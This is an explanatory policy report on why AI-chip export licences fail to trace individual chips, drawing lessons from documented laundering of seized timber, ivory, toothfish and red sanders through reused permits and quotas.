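# Tracing Compute Licences: How Export Permits for AI Chips Come Apart from the Chips

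## What a compute licence authorises and what it leaves unrecorded

A compute licence is a government's permission to send AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI systems, to a named recipient abroad for a stated use. The United States began restricting advanced chips for China in October 2022, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, and has revised its rules repeatedly since. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences, each for a set quantity of a particular chip model. After export, people resell the chips, move them between buildings and rent out their computing power. A licence alone does not provide traceability, which is the ability to follow a particular chip from its licence through every holder to its present location or its destruction.

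The United States restricts chip exports for military reasons. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) quotes BIS on its aim of keeping China from getting chips used for advanced weapons and military AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives practical reasons for controlling chips rather than the AI itself. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but a chip is a physical object that a supplier can decline to deliver. A few firms dominate the key steps of chip production. Large AI projects are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The paper also argues that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify.

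That last claim is true of a chip on a test bench. Identifying the chip and knowing who has it a year later require records, because measuring its speed can't establish either. Sastry and colleagues list an international chip registry among the possible policies, and they include diversion (moving a chip to a recipient, place or use that its authorisation does not cover) among the risks.

### The people on the paper

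BIS defines the parties to a licensed sale. The applicant is normally the exporter. The purchaser is the person abroad who has agreed to buy. An intermediate consignee is an agent, such as a freight forwarder, who takes possession of the goods in order to deliver them. The ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad who receives them, and the end user is whoever finally uses them. One company can be purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user at once.

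These definitions leave out the customers of AI data centres, who rent computing power over a network and never handle the chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) partly fills this gap for sales to China and Macau. It requires applicants to list the intended remote users who are located in, or belong to companies headquartered in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

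Official records of the same sale can name different parties. According to Shipping Solutions, a vendor of export software, most licences have entries for the purchaser and the end user, but the electronic system in which exporters declare their shipments has neither. The agencies do not require the licence and the declaration to match. The records can show even less when the buyer is a foreign reseller. The Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023) describes a reseller who, for competitive reasons, refuses to tell the American seller who its customers are. Asking the reseller counts as due diligence, even if it does not answer. Licence applicants have a stricter duty, because BIS's *Part 748*, the chapter of the export regulations on applications, requires them to disclose the names and addresses of all parties to the transaction.

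### Licences, exceptions and allocations

Under BIS's *Part 750*, a licence covers the items, end uses and parties that the applicant described. A licence obtained with a false or misleading statement is void from the day of issue.

A licence exception lets an exporter send a controlled item without an individual licence if the sale meets set conditions. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) compares two exceptions that leave very different records, both for certain chips not used in data centres. Under one, the exporter notified BIS, waited 25 days and received a licence number. Under the other, it did not have to notify BIS. Both required a written purchase order, so in the second case the main evidence of the sale was in the files of the companies involved. Some sales needed no permission. Reuters reports that until November 2026, companies in Singapore and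 several other countries could buy advanced chips for their data centres without a licence.

An allocation is the maximum quantity that a country or company may receive in a period, and the exporter still needs authority for each sale within that limit. Under the regulation text that CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026, an applicant files a separate licence application for each country that has an allocation of computing power, and adds up the computing power of the chips bound for that country. Another passage on CustomsMobile barred certain approved companies from placing more than 25% of their AI computing power outside specified places. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS abolished the data-centre authorisation scheme behind that limit in November 2026.

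Whether BIS grants a licence can depend on a chip's route as well as its destination. An export leaves the United States for another country, a re-export goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes the holder or use of a chip within one foreign country. Since January 2026 BIS has considered exports of some advanced chips from the United States to China case by case, but it presumes that it will refuse re-exports and in-country transfers of the same models. A firm in Texas may therefore get permission to send a chip to Shanghai, while a firm in Singapore that already owns an identical one should expect a refusal. Once both chips are in Shanghai, an inspector cannot tell from the hardware which route each one took.

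### Measuring a chip

The US rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP): the operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the 2026 licences for China, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so:

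TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Multiplying the number of operations by the length of the numbers stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter numbers. A chip that does half as many operations on numbers twice as long gets the same score.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the entry that lists controlled chips. Mondaq reports that the entry's main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. The H200's TPP is more than three times that. The entry also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per unit of area is high enough. This provision is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a controlled one. BIS applies its case-by-case policy for China only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

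Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of all the chips counted together. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing uses a threshold of 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying a calculation by TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That implies a rounded TPP of 16,000 per chip, close to the figure above. With the unrounded figure, it takes 758 H200s to exceed the threshold.

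Totals like this are convenient for setting ceilings, but they are a poor way to identify the chips involved. A total of 15.8 million could be 1,000 H200s or about 3,300 chips that just reach the 4,800 threshold.

### Four links from permission to use

To trace a chip, somebody has to connect four pairs of facts:

1. the authorisation and the quantity shipped under it;
2. the quantity shipped and the individual chips in it;
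3. each chip and its present holder and place;
4. each chip and the person who uses its computing power.

The quantity a licence authorises routinely differs from the quantity shipped. BIS's rules let an applicant give a reasonable estimate of what it will ship while the licence is valid, so a licence for 1,000 chips is not evidence that 1,000 chips left the country. BIS's *Part 750* also sometimes lets an exporter ship more than the value shown on the licence, though not after it has shipped the full quantity. If nobody deducts each shipment from the licence, an exporter can use the same permission twice, and a government that adds up its licences will not know how much computing power has left the country.

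The link between a licensed quantity and particular chips is weaker. For the China sales, BIS requires an independent American laboratory to review every shipment before export. But the laboratory may test a representative sample, its task is to confirm performance, and the rule does not require it or the exporter to record serial numbers. The November 2026 rule requires monthly reports on certain sales to American-owned companies in five countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what they must contain: the parties, the destination, the control classification, the product name and stock code, the TPP, the quantity and the date. None of these details identifies an individual H200. An older BIS reporting requirement likewise covers a classification and a number of units. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, so an individual licence may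 well require more. Where it does not, any chip of the right model can pass for a licensed one, and an investigator who finds a smuggled chip cannot tell from the official record which sale it came from.

Even if the exporter hands over a list of serial numbers that is accurate on the day of shipment, the list starts to go out of date with the first resale. BIS does not require notice when the ultimate consignee changes its address within the same country, or when the exporter uses a different intermediate consignee in that country (except in a consolidated shipment). Reuters reports that Nvidia's defenders argue the company cannot track all its products after sale. If nobody else tracks them either, diversion goes unnoticed until a chip turns up somewhere it should not be.

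Finally, the company using a chip may not be the one that owns it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. (BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already forbade this.) In such a case the chip never moves, every customs document remains true, and even a perfect location record would not show that a company that could not lawfully have bought the chip was using it. Since November 2026 a change of customers can require permission, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the requirement applies to the chips regardless of who first exported them. To enforce it, someone must know which chips serve which customer.

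### A licence for 1,000 chips

In a hypothetical case, BIS licenses an American exporter to send 1,000 H200s to a data centre operator in Malaysia. The exporter ships 700, and the operator resells 100 of them to other firms. Months later, Malaysian customs officers seize 50 H200s at a port. Everyone involved reports only totals, not serial numbers.

The exporter has 300 chips left to ship, but the other holdings can only be given as ranges. If all 50 seized chips came from the resold batch, the operator still holds 600 and its buyers hold 50. If they all came from the operator's own racks, it holds 550 and the buyers hold 100. The seized chips may also have reached Malaysia through a sale unrelated to this licence, in which case all 700 shipped chips are still in private hands.

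| Question | What the totals show | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips may the exporter still send? | 300 | Shipments deducted from the licence |
| How many does the operator hold? | 550 to 600 | Serial numbers of the resold and seized chips, and a physical check |
| How many do its buyers hold? | 50 to 100 | The same |
| Did the seized chips come from this licence? | No answer | Serial numbers of the 700 shipped |
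| Where are the other chips now? | No answer | Records of later moves, or a technical check of location |
| Who runs programs on them? | No answer | The data centre's customer records |

The 50 seized chips may have come from the resold batch, in which case investigators should suspect the buyers, or from the racks, in which case they should suspect the operator. The resale itself may or may not have been lawful. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for many transfers within Malaysia, and the figure "100 resold" does not show whether anyone had one.

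Totals are easy to collect, show when an exporter ships more than its licence allows, and reveal little about a company's business. They would be nearly enough if nobody ever resold, moved or lost a chip. They also limit how far a dishonest holder can misuse a licence, and the example shows by how much.

A document is tradable paper when its value lies in the goods that someone can make it cover. A US licence is not supposed to work this way, since it applies only to the parties and uses in the application, but one that identifies goods by model and number can be made to cover any chips of that model. Suppose the Malaysian operator holds 550 chips from the shipment and wants to hide smuggled ones among them. An inspector who has seen only the licence will accept up to 1,000 H200s, so the operator can hide 450. If the inspector also has the export record, the limit falls to 700 and the operator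 can hide 150. Reports of the resale and the seizure reduce that to at most 50. The exact figure is uncertain because the inspector cannot be sure that the seized chips came from these racks. Even complete totals would not reveal that an operator had sold a licensed chip and replaced it with a smuggled one, because the count would stay the same.

The 50 chips in the customs warehouse raise the same difficulty. BIS's rules require applicants for a US licence to say if they know that US customs or export enforcement officers have seized the goods. The rule doesn't cover applicants who are unaware of a seizure, or these chips, which Malaysia holds. If the Malaysian state sells them, the buyer will receive a genuine receipt for 50 H200s, which could be used for any 50 H200s if it doesn't list serial numbers.

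## When seized goods are sold back into legal trade

Forest and wildlife agencies have long had to deal with receipts like the one for those 50 chips. Officers seize contraband, and a court or ministry then transfers ownership to the state, which is called forfeiture. The state sells the goods because they are valuable and cost money to store, and it gives the buyer papers so that he can move and resell them. The goods are now legal, although somebody obtained them illegally. Giving illegally obtained goods the documents of legal ones is called laundering, and the buyer does this himself when he uses the same papers for goods that the state never seized.

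Suppose a forestry office sells 100 confiscated logs with a certificate for "100 logs of rosewood". The buyer exports the logs, shows the certificate at the port and keeps it. If he also has 400 smuggled logs, he can use it four more times. Officials can stop this by cancelling the certificate at its first use. But he can still sell the confiscated logs at home, where nobody asks for papers, and use the certificate to export 100 smuggled ones. That puts 200 logs on the market with papers for 100. Marking each log and listing the marks on the certificate prevents this swap. Officials still need to cancel the certificate, because otherwise he can cut the same 100 marks into new logs and use it again.

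The Cambodia Daily reports that in 2014 undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a British campaign group, found traders in Laos who used auction papers to export up to five times the timber they had bought, mixing it with their own hidden stocks. This is the most direct evidence that timber traders reuse auction papers, but it comes from campaigners rather than a court, and "up to five times" describes the worst case. The Lao Ministry of Industry and Commerce later told provinces, in its *Order No. 2071/MOIC.DIMEX on Auction of Government's Seized Timbers Nationwide*, to advertise auctions widely and have a committee assess the wood. These rules help the state get a fair price, but they don't stop a buyer from using the same certificate twice.

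### Cambodia's timber sales

Cambodian law requires the government to sell seized timber at public auction. In March 2013 the government signed a deal with Try Pheap's company. Try Pheap was a timber magnate who had advised Prime Minister Hun Sen. According to The Cambodia Daily's *Try Pheap Given Exclusive Rights to Seized Wood*, the company paid about $3.4 million for the right to collect up to 4,871 cubic metres of luxury wood that officials had seized across the country. The Cambodia Daily's *Timber Trader Try Pheap Linked to Vast Logging Racket* describes his exclusive right to seized wood as a breach of the auction requirement.

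The company's spokesman said staff showed provincial forestry officials a letter that let the company "move the wood freely". A month before the deal, the company had also received the right to buy all the wood felled on plantations in Ratanakkiri province, where it collected about 30 cubic metres a day. This gave it two lawful sources of wood in the same province. Chhay Thy, an investigator for the Cambodian rights group Adhoc, said that once officials had stamped wood as the company's, it could travel legally. But an officer at a checkpoint cannot tell from a stamp with the owner's name whether a log came from a government store, a plantation or a protected forest.

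Marking logs by source would have been practical. *Cost of Luxury*, an investigation by the British campaign group Global Witness, reports that Try Pheap's subcontractors marked the trees they felled with individual codes.

The amount of seized wood the state sold in these years is unknown. A forestry official showed reporters a record of a sale in January 2014. Try Pheap's shipping manager described two more sales, in April and May, which the official had never heard of. A finance ministry official said the Forestry Administration had the auction records, but the administration's director said he had "no idea" how much wood it was selling. An agriculture ministry official said the papers were in the office of the auction committee's chairman, who said he did not know he was on the committee.

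| Sale or handover | Cubic metres | Payment | What is missing or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Up to 4,871 | $3.4 million | Quantity collected |
| January 2014 | 6,000 | $1.5 million | Where the wood went |
| April 2014 | Undisclosed | $4 million, according to the buyer's shipping manager | Official confirmation, quantity |
| May 2014 | Undisclosed | Over $2 million, according to the same man | Official confirmation, quantity |
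| From July 2014 | Over 1,500 at a preliminary count | None reported | Final total, proof of destruction |
| Mid-2016 | 60,000 | $15 million | Whether later private sales were of the same wood |

The low prices also weakened the penalty for illegal logging. In January 2014 Try Pheap paid an average of $250 per cubic metre, though the lot may have contained cheaper wood. The Cambodia Daily found Cambodian thnong, a luxury timber that made up most recent seizures, advertised online for $3,850. A logger who lost thnong to the police and bought it back at $250 would pay about 6.5% of that asking price, and he would have papers for it. Global Witness told the newspaper that the original illegal logger usually profits from such auctions. It also said that in Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of Congo the officer who seizes the timber keeps 10% of the proceeds, which gives him a reason to want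 more illegal timber to seize.

In Cambodia, the sales, the prices and the missing records are well documented, but it is only a suspicion, though a reasonable one, that Try Pheap used the papers from these sales to launder other wood. Loggers whom reporters met in a national park in December 2013 said he was paying them. His shipping manager denied that the company logged illegally or encouraged others to do so, and said it simply bought at auction. Radio Free Asia's *China's Appetite for Luxury Rosewood Fuels Illegal Timber Trade in Cambodia* reports that Try Pheap did not answer Global Witness's request for comment.

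In July 2014 the prime minister's cabinet gave two of his companies what it called "waste wood" from government stores. The Phnom Penh Post reported that the companies had to destroy some of it and could export the rest, and that much of it was thought to be luxury timber held as evidence in criminal cases. If so, the state was disposing of wood that it had seized but perhaps did not yet own. The newspaper later obtained minutes of an August meeting that mentioned about 1,600 cubic metres of Siamese rosewood, worth more than $35 million, which the companies were supposed to destroy. Conservation International, an environmental group at the meeting, had seen no sign that they had done so, and a forestry official told the newspaper that what happened to the wood afterwards was outside his agency's mandate.

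CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, has required a permit to export Siamese rosewood since 2013. In The Phnom Penh Post's *Timber by the numbers*, the official responsible for these permits says Cambodia approved no exports. Yet in March 2014 a trader in Shenzhen showed EIA investigators a Vietnamese re-export permit for rosewood from Cambodia. If the permit was genuine and correctly named the origin, some rosewood had left Cambodia without the required papers, though it may not have come from a government store.

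Hun Sen stopped the timber auctions in March 2016, admitting that they had not curbed illegal logging. He reversed the decision two months later, according to The Cambodia Daily's *Government Sets Dates for Timber Auctions*. By then a task force had seized 70,000 cubic metres of timber, mostly on plantations, around sawmills and in state forests, but no company on whose land it found timber had been charged. A news report relayed in Open Development Cambodia's *Environment and natural resources* says 60,000 cubic metres sold at auction for $15 million, $3 million above the reserve price. Another, in Open Development Cambodia's *After abandoning auctions, government sells off seized timber*, says the government sold more than 10,000 cubic metres privately because too few people wanted to bid. This may have been the rest of the 70,000, but nobody can be sure without a published account for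 each lot.

Cambodia has since advertised at least one sale in more detail. The Phnom Penh Post's *Agriculture ministry auctioning seized illegal timber* describes a December 2024 notice for the sale of 5,365 cubic metres of timber and other forest products, with a base value of about $450,000. The notice gave a deadline for documents and a date for opening the bids. These details make it easier to check whether the sale is fair, but not what the buyer later does with the papers.

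### Red sanders and Myanmar's seized timber

Red sanders is a valuable timber from southern India. India has a zero export quota for wood from wild trees, but it allows the export of confiscated wood. So a wild log that nobody could legally export can become exportable after officers seize it.

The Central Board of Indirect Taxes and Customs' *Disposal of Red Sanders seized by DRI and Customs field formations* (2025) lists export limits of 1,907.365 tonnes for Customs and 3,857.564 tonnes for the Directorate of Revenue Intelligence (DRI), India's anti-smuggling agency, or about 5,765 tonnes in total. In 2013 the DRI was allocated 1,200 tonnes. Because these quantities are fixed, a new seizure does not automatically increase permitted exports, but the government can raise the limit as stocks grow.

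The procedure is much stricter than requiring only a letter from a ministry. A state trading company grades the wood and invites bids, and a committee sets the price. Customs or the DRI issues a certificate of origin, and the foreign trade directorate grants an export licence once the environment ministry and the CITES authority agree. Customs and the DRI have separate allocations, so a Customs office must get the DRI's authorisation before exporting wood that the DRI seized. This lets officials count each shipment against the right allocation.

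The Board's own officials found that the system was barely moving any wood. They warned that stocks kept growing, took up space, cost money to guard and lost value as the wood aged and rotted. They also warned that someone could replace the red sanders in a store with inferior wood of the same weight. Weighing the stock wouldn't reveal the swap, and the valuable wood would already be on the black market. The officials do not cite a case of this happening.

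In Myanmar, critics distrusted the seller. The elected government had seized about 200,000 tons of illegal timber before the military took power in February 2021. OCCRP's *Myanmar Military Leaders Looking to "Fund Coup" with Auction of Illegal Timber* (2021) cites EIA's report that the state-run Myanmar Timber Enterprise would auction this stock to international traders, who had to deposit $10,000 before bidding. EIA called the auction system opaque and accused the junta of selling the timber to pay for repression. Even perfect marks on every log would not have resolved this distrust of the seller. The article covers the planned auction and does not establish how much of the stock was sold or whether buyers later reused the papers.

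### The ivory registrations of 1986

CITES members faced a similar decision in the 1980s about stocks of ivory, most of which belonged to traders rather than governments. The members had agreed that from 1986 African countries would export raw ivory only within annual quotas, but large stocks were already in countries with no wild African elephants. The members gave these countries one chance to register this ivory, by 1 December 1986, and make it eligible for trade.

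CITES's *Secretariat Report on Operation of the Quota System* (1987) records that twelve states registered 118,884 tusks. Burundi registered 17,848 (89.5 tonnes) and Singapore 55,819 (270.5 tonnes), together 62% of the tusks. The secretariat, which administers the treaty, acknowledged that all of Burundi's ivory and most of Singapore's had left its countries of origin illegally, but registration under the treaty's rules openly made it legal.

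The secretariat defended it on several grounds. Neither Burundi nor Singapore had prohibited imports of ivory without papers from the country of origin before agreeing to follow CITES procedures, so there was no legal basis for confiscating it. The registration rule also did not require proof of lawful origin. The members feared that if they excluded the old stocks, countries would keep letting in newly poached ivory as "old stock" for years, which a closed list would at least prevent. The secretariat added that most delegates had not realised how large some of the stocks were.

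But the deadline also encouraged traders to move ivory to wherever they could register it. Macau registered 22 tonnes, although a CITES officer had seen several times that amount there earlier in the year. The authorities suggested that traders had smuggled much of it out, probably to Singapore. At least 100 tonnes of Singapore's declared stock was believed to have arrived recently from Somalia, Burundi and Dubai. Burundi sent its registered tusks to Belgium in late 1986, and around the same time another 26 tonnes went from Burundi to Singapore without CITES documents. Someone also asked a British air freight company to arrange the import of a tonne of ivory. The request came with a letter that appeared to bear the seal of Burundi's customs director. According to the letter, officials had confiscated the ivory over ten years, but the secretariat did not establish whether that was true.

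About a decade later, African Wildlife Foundation's *Ivory Stocks Pile Up* relayed a report that Burundi held 86 tons of ivory. Burundi has no elephants and had shipped almost all its registered stock in 1986. The figure suggests that clearing one stock did not prevent another from forming, though the foundation does not say where the new ivory came from.

Somalia's stock was easier to control. Its government owned about 17,000 tusks, stored in a police compound in Mogadishu, and observers feared that they would become a cover for smuggled tusks. Two CITES officers inspected the stock, and the government then sold all of it to one trader in Hong Kong. After the sale, nobody could keep adding poached tusks to the stock and passing them off as part of the old supply.

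The 1986 system also marked each tusk with the country, a tusk number, the year and the weight, and a computer in Britain compared each new shipment with earlier ones. Late that year a Hong Kong trader applied for permits to send ivory to Macau, using many tusk numbers that had already appeared on an earlier permit. The secretariat had already told Macau that the new permits were valid, which was true in the sense that Hong Kong had issued them. Only the check on individual tusks revealed the fraud, and Hong Kong cancelled the permits. The system caught this documented fraud in time because Hong Kong had promptly sent copies of the permits.

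Most duplicate numbers had innocent explanations. Marks in felt pen became hard to read, and clerks mistyped or misread numbers. Two South African provinces gave the same numbers to several hundred tusks, and a trader in Sudan started again from 1 on each of five permits. Investigators still had to check each duplicate for fraud. Counting the tusks was also difficult. One part of the CITES report gives Burundi's registered stock as 17,848 tusks and another gives it as 18,148, with almost the same weight.

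Marks also disappear when goods are processed. A unique number on a log, for example, is of little use for tracing wood that is exported as table legs. CITES controlled carved ivory less strictly than raw tusks, and the secretariat warned that traders were setting up carving operations in West Africa, the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan to take advantage of this. EIA later made a similar complaint about an exemption for semi-processed rosewood.

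### Special papers for toothfish

CCAMLR, the international commission that manages fishing in Antarctic waters, has rules for tracing toothfish, an expensive fish that poachers catch in the Southern Ocean. Under its *Catch Documentation Scheme for Dissostichus spp* (2022), a legal catch needs a catch document, and each later export document lists that document's number and the weight of the fish. A state that sells confiscated toothfish can issue a special catch document, which must explain how the fish entered trade, so later buyers can see that it was confiscated.

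The state must immediately report each special document to CCAMLR's secretariat, which informs the other members. A committee reviews all cases once a year. As far as practicable, members must also make sure that the people behind the illegal catch, including the vessel's owners and companies that provided services to it, do not benefit from the sale. Importing countries may refuse the fish even if the papers are in order. The United States has prohibited imports of toothfish with these special documents.

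The procedure is stricter for a country outside the scheme. A member must request the document on its behalf, describe the seizure and explain what it did to verify the species and weight. Other members have 14 days to comment. After the first such document, the committee decides whether that country may receive another without applying to cooperate with the scheme. Without this check, a country could repeatedly seize poached fish and rely on CCAMLR to make it saleable.

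Individual fish don't have serial numbers, so the scheme depends on weights and linked electronic records. Customs officers compare the export papers with the central database and can inspect the shipment. A forged document would probably fail this check, but a dishonest exporter could still substitute other fish of the same species and weight.

### Deducting seized drugs from permitted supply

Even if every paper matches its goods, selling contraband can increase the total legal supply. The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs has a rule against this, which United Nations (1964) prints in full. Article 21 limits how much of each drug a country may make and import in a year:

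new supply ≤ lawful use + exports + permitted additions to stock − seized drugs released for lawful use

Here "new supply" means manufacture plus imports, and "lawful use" includes making other drugs. The treaty has further terms for special government stocks. Governments must also send the international drug control board annual figures on the drugs they seize and what they do with them.

Suppose a country's hospitals use 100 kilograms of a drug a year, and the country neither exports the drug nor adds to its stocks. The police seize 20 kilograms, which the government gives to hospitals. If factories still make 100 kilograms, the country has 120 for a lawful need of 100, and the extra 20 could end up back in illegal trade. Deducting the seized 20 kilograms limits factories to making 80.

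If factories have already made 100 kilograms when the seizure happens, the treaty carries the excess of 20 into the next year, when they may make 80 if need stays the same and there are no further seizures. Over the two years, hospitals need 200 kilograms and receive 180 from factories and 20 from the police, so the seized 20 kilograms replace new supply without adding to the total.

The deduction works only if governments report their seizures, because a government that hides the 20 kilograms gets its extra supply. It also needs a lawful supply to subtract from, and where there is none, every confiscated item the state releases adds to legal trade. India cannot reduce a wild red sanders quota that is already zero, and Cambodia had no legal harvest that it could cut to offset sales of seized rosewood.

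AI chips are closer to medicines in this respect, because they have a large legal market. If a government released 50 seized H200s for use in a country with an allocation of computing power, the licensing authority could deduct their combined TPP of 791,600 from that allocation. This would keep the total constant, but it would not replace a list of serial numbers.

### Whether to sell or destroy

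The case for selling is mostly financial. Indian officials must pay to guard wood that loses value every year, and Cambodia's 2016 auction reportedly raised $15 million. The African Wildlife Foundation notes that poor countries with large ivory stocks face pressure to reopen trade because they need money for conservation. Proceeds can also pay for enforcement. CCAMLR lets states put money from confiscated toothfish into a fund for its documentation scheme, and the CITES secretariat suggested in 1987 that some proceeds from confiscated ivory should support elephant surveys and wildlife management.

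Opponents reply that the money gives governments a reason to tolerate the crime. Global Witness argues for burning seized timber so that nobody profits from it. In *CITES CoP18*, the International Fund for Animal Welfare opposes sales of stockpiled ivory because any legal market creates opportunities for laundering, and says it has seen no evidence that adequate control is possible. Unsold stockpiles also carry risks. A later CITES document points to record ivory seizures in 2019 as a reason to ask whether stockpiled ivory was reaching illegal trade, and calls for governments to secure and count their stocks and consider destroying them.

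Destruction is the safer choice when a state cannot identify the goods or trust its own officials, but it still needs witnesses and a count of the goods. Cambodia handed rosewood to companies for destruction, which was arguably worse than auctioning it, since the companies apparently paid nothing and nobody checked what they did with the wood.

A sale can be reasonably safe if someone independent of the seizing agency counts and marks each item, and the sale document lists the marks and states that the goods were confiscated. A central office must then cancel the document, or the part already used, at each export or resale. Preventing the original offenders from buying the goods back cheaply requires checks on who is behind each bid and a reserve price near market value. The state should deduct what it releases from any existing quota. If there is no other lawful supply, a single sale of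 a closed and inspected stock is less dangerous than regular auctions, which give smugglers a permanent explanation for new goods.

A government can also avoid creating resale papers by keeping the goods in public use. Cambodia briefly tried this in 2016, when it gave seized timber to its education ministry for schools and teachers' housing. Hun Sen said he abandoned the plan because the ministry could not afford to haul the wood away. Fifty chips would be much easier to move, and a public laboratory that kept them would need an inventory of their serial numbers but no resale papers.

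## When quotas and permits are traded or reused

Governments also create permits before the goods exist or arrive, by giving companies allocations of timber to cut or gas to import. An allocation has no price if everyone who wants one can have it. It gains a price once the government allows less than buyers want, because the goods then cost more inside the controlled market than outside:

most a trader will pay for permission = price inside − price outside − cost of bringing the goods in

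Suppose a kilogram of refrigerant gas costs €10 abroad and €40 in the importing market, and shipping costs €2. Permission to import a kilogram is then worth up to €28. A trader who reuses an old permit saves the same €28. If inspectors catch one reuse in twenty, the penalty has to exceed €560 a kilogram to make reuse unprofitable on average.

When permits are scarce, people may sell them, collect them through shell companies or reuse them, and these practices do different amounts of harm. A company may lawfully sell its quota for 100 tonnes to a competitor, which leaves the total unchanged. A speculator may set up ten shell companies to collect ten newcomers' shares. The total on paper is still unchanged, but officials no longer know who is behind the imports, and a shell can import more than its share and then close. Reusing a permit, as with the certificate for 100 rosewood logs, directly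 pushes the total over the limit.

Whether officials notice depends on their records. Five gaps recur in the cases below.

| Missing record | What a dishonest holder can do |
|---|---|
| Unique identity | Show the permit for any similar goods, or apply several times under different names |
| Expiry | Save old permits and use them when the limit has become tighter |
| Cancellation on use | Show the same permit again |
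| Customs link | Import more than the quota, or declare different quantities in two countries |
| Stock check | Obtain or keep permits for goods that do not exist |

### Timber quotas in Laos

Laos grants logging quotas for forest due to be cleared for a mine, dam, road or power line. The holders are usually politically connected businessmen, and several do no logging themselves. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Manufactured Legality* (2026) describes what they do with the quotas, based on visits to four Lao provinces in 2024 and 2025.

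In January 2024, a Vietnamese trader bought a logging quota of 5,000 cubic metres in Sekong province at a nominal $30 per cubic metre. A source close to him said bribes added $20 per cubic metre and put the true cost at about $250,000, which matches 5,000 cubic metres at $50 each. One of his logging managers said that for every 1,000 cubic metres felled, the crew would list 600 or 700. At that rate, a quota of 5,000 covers about 7,100 to 8,300 cubic metres, which fits the trader's statement that he logged 7,000 to 8,000. Under-reporting also lowers the cost per cubic metre, from $50 at the permitted volume to about $33 at 7,500 cubic metres, if the bribes do not rise with the extra wood.

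Forestry officials are supposed to measure the logs and stamp them with a hammer mark. In this case the loggers did it themselves. The logs had marks and numbers, but no independent person had checked the stock.

The company that sold the quota also exported timber for other traders. Its owner told EIA that he wrote two invoices for each shipment, an accurate one for the importing country and one with a lower quantity for Lao customs. On a load of 30 cubic metres he might pay tax on 15 and a bribe on the rest. Comparing the two invoices would expose the fraud, and EIA recommends that Vietnam pilot such comparisons with its neighbours.

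Export papers cost much more than the quota. Another holder in Sekong charged about $18,000 for a truck carrying up to 100 cubic metres, and traders in Savannakhet province said they paid up to $50,000 for about 200. That is $180 to $250 per cubic metre for a full load, compared with $50 for the right to fell the trees. The fees also cover factory space and protection from officials, so they don't show what the papers alone cost. But they suggest that traders pay mainly to get the wood across the border.

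Salavan province officially has no logging quotas, yet its companies are among the largest Lao suppliers of timber to Vietnam. At one factory there, investigators saw rows of weathered logs by the entrance. A worker said they came from military auctions years earlier, and a trader who rented space in the factory said they were for show and called them "my quota materials". Fresh illegal logs arrived at night. A company can keep using the same old logs to justify new ones indefinitely if nobody deducts each export from the original purchase.

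Much of this evidence comes from traders, who may have exaggerated to investigators what they could arrange. The people EIA approached for comment gave no substantive reply. The trade is also a small part of Vietnam's supply, since Laos and Cambodia account for about 5% to 9% of its timber import shipments. Vietnam requires extra documents for timber from countries it considers risky, but these come from the same officials whose documents it already doubts.

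### Cambodian logs and Vietnamese quotas

In 2016 the government of Gia Lai, a Vietnamese province on the Cambodian border, issued quotas to import 300,000 cubic metres of logs from Cambodia. Cambodia had banned most log exports in November 2006, and in 2016 it closed its border with Vietnam to all timber trade. The logs were therefore very unlikely to have a lawful Cambodian export permit, but the Vietnamese quotas did not depend on one.

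The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Serial Offender* reports that companies with quotas then sent hundreds of loggers into protected areas in Cambodia. Small trucks carried the logs past the official crossings to depots in Vietnamese border army compounds, where Vietnamese officials measured and taxed them. From then on, the wood was legal in Vietnam. Traders alleged that officials took $45 per cubic metre, which would come to $13.5 million for the full quota. The province's chairman later lost his post but did not face criminal charges. The two countries' customs records were not linked, though officials who wanted the trade would probably have ignored such a link.

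The quotas had apparently ended by the 2017–18 logging season, but the timber trade continued. Importers declared 178,000 cubic metres of Cambodian logs and sawn timber to Vietnam in six months. Some traders now advertised timber "without papers" because they had less need to make it look legal. Abolishing a corrupt permit removes the market for that permit but may not stop the trade in the goods.

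Cambodian logging permits had a different fault, in that they could cover timber cut somewhere else. At the Lower Sesan 2 dam, a company had the right to clear the area that the reservoir would flood. Timber continued to leave the site while the reservoir was filling, and EIA traced some of it to forest up to 20 kilometres away. In Phnom Prich Wildlife Sanctuary, investigators found bare fields where the logs had supposedly been cut, which a visit or a satellite image would have shown. Timber also kept going to Vietnam from concessions whose licences the government had cancelled.

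### Amazon permits for trees that are not there

In the Brazilian Amazon, a false figure can enter the records before anyone cuts a tree. A landowner who wants to log hires a forest engineer to survey the valuable trees, and the state issues a permit based on the survey. The permitted volume becomes a credit in an electronic system, and sellers pass credits on with the timber. If the engineer reports 50 cubic metres of ipê, an expensive hardwood used for decking, and only 30 are standing, the landowner has 20 cubic metres of surplus credits. He can use them to pass off ipê from an Indigenous reserve or a national park as timber from his own land.

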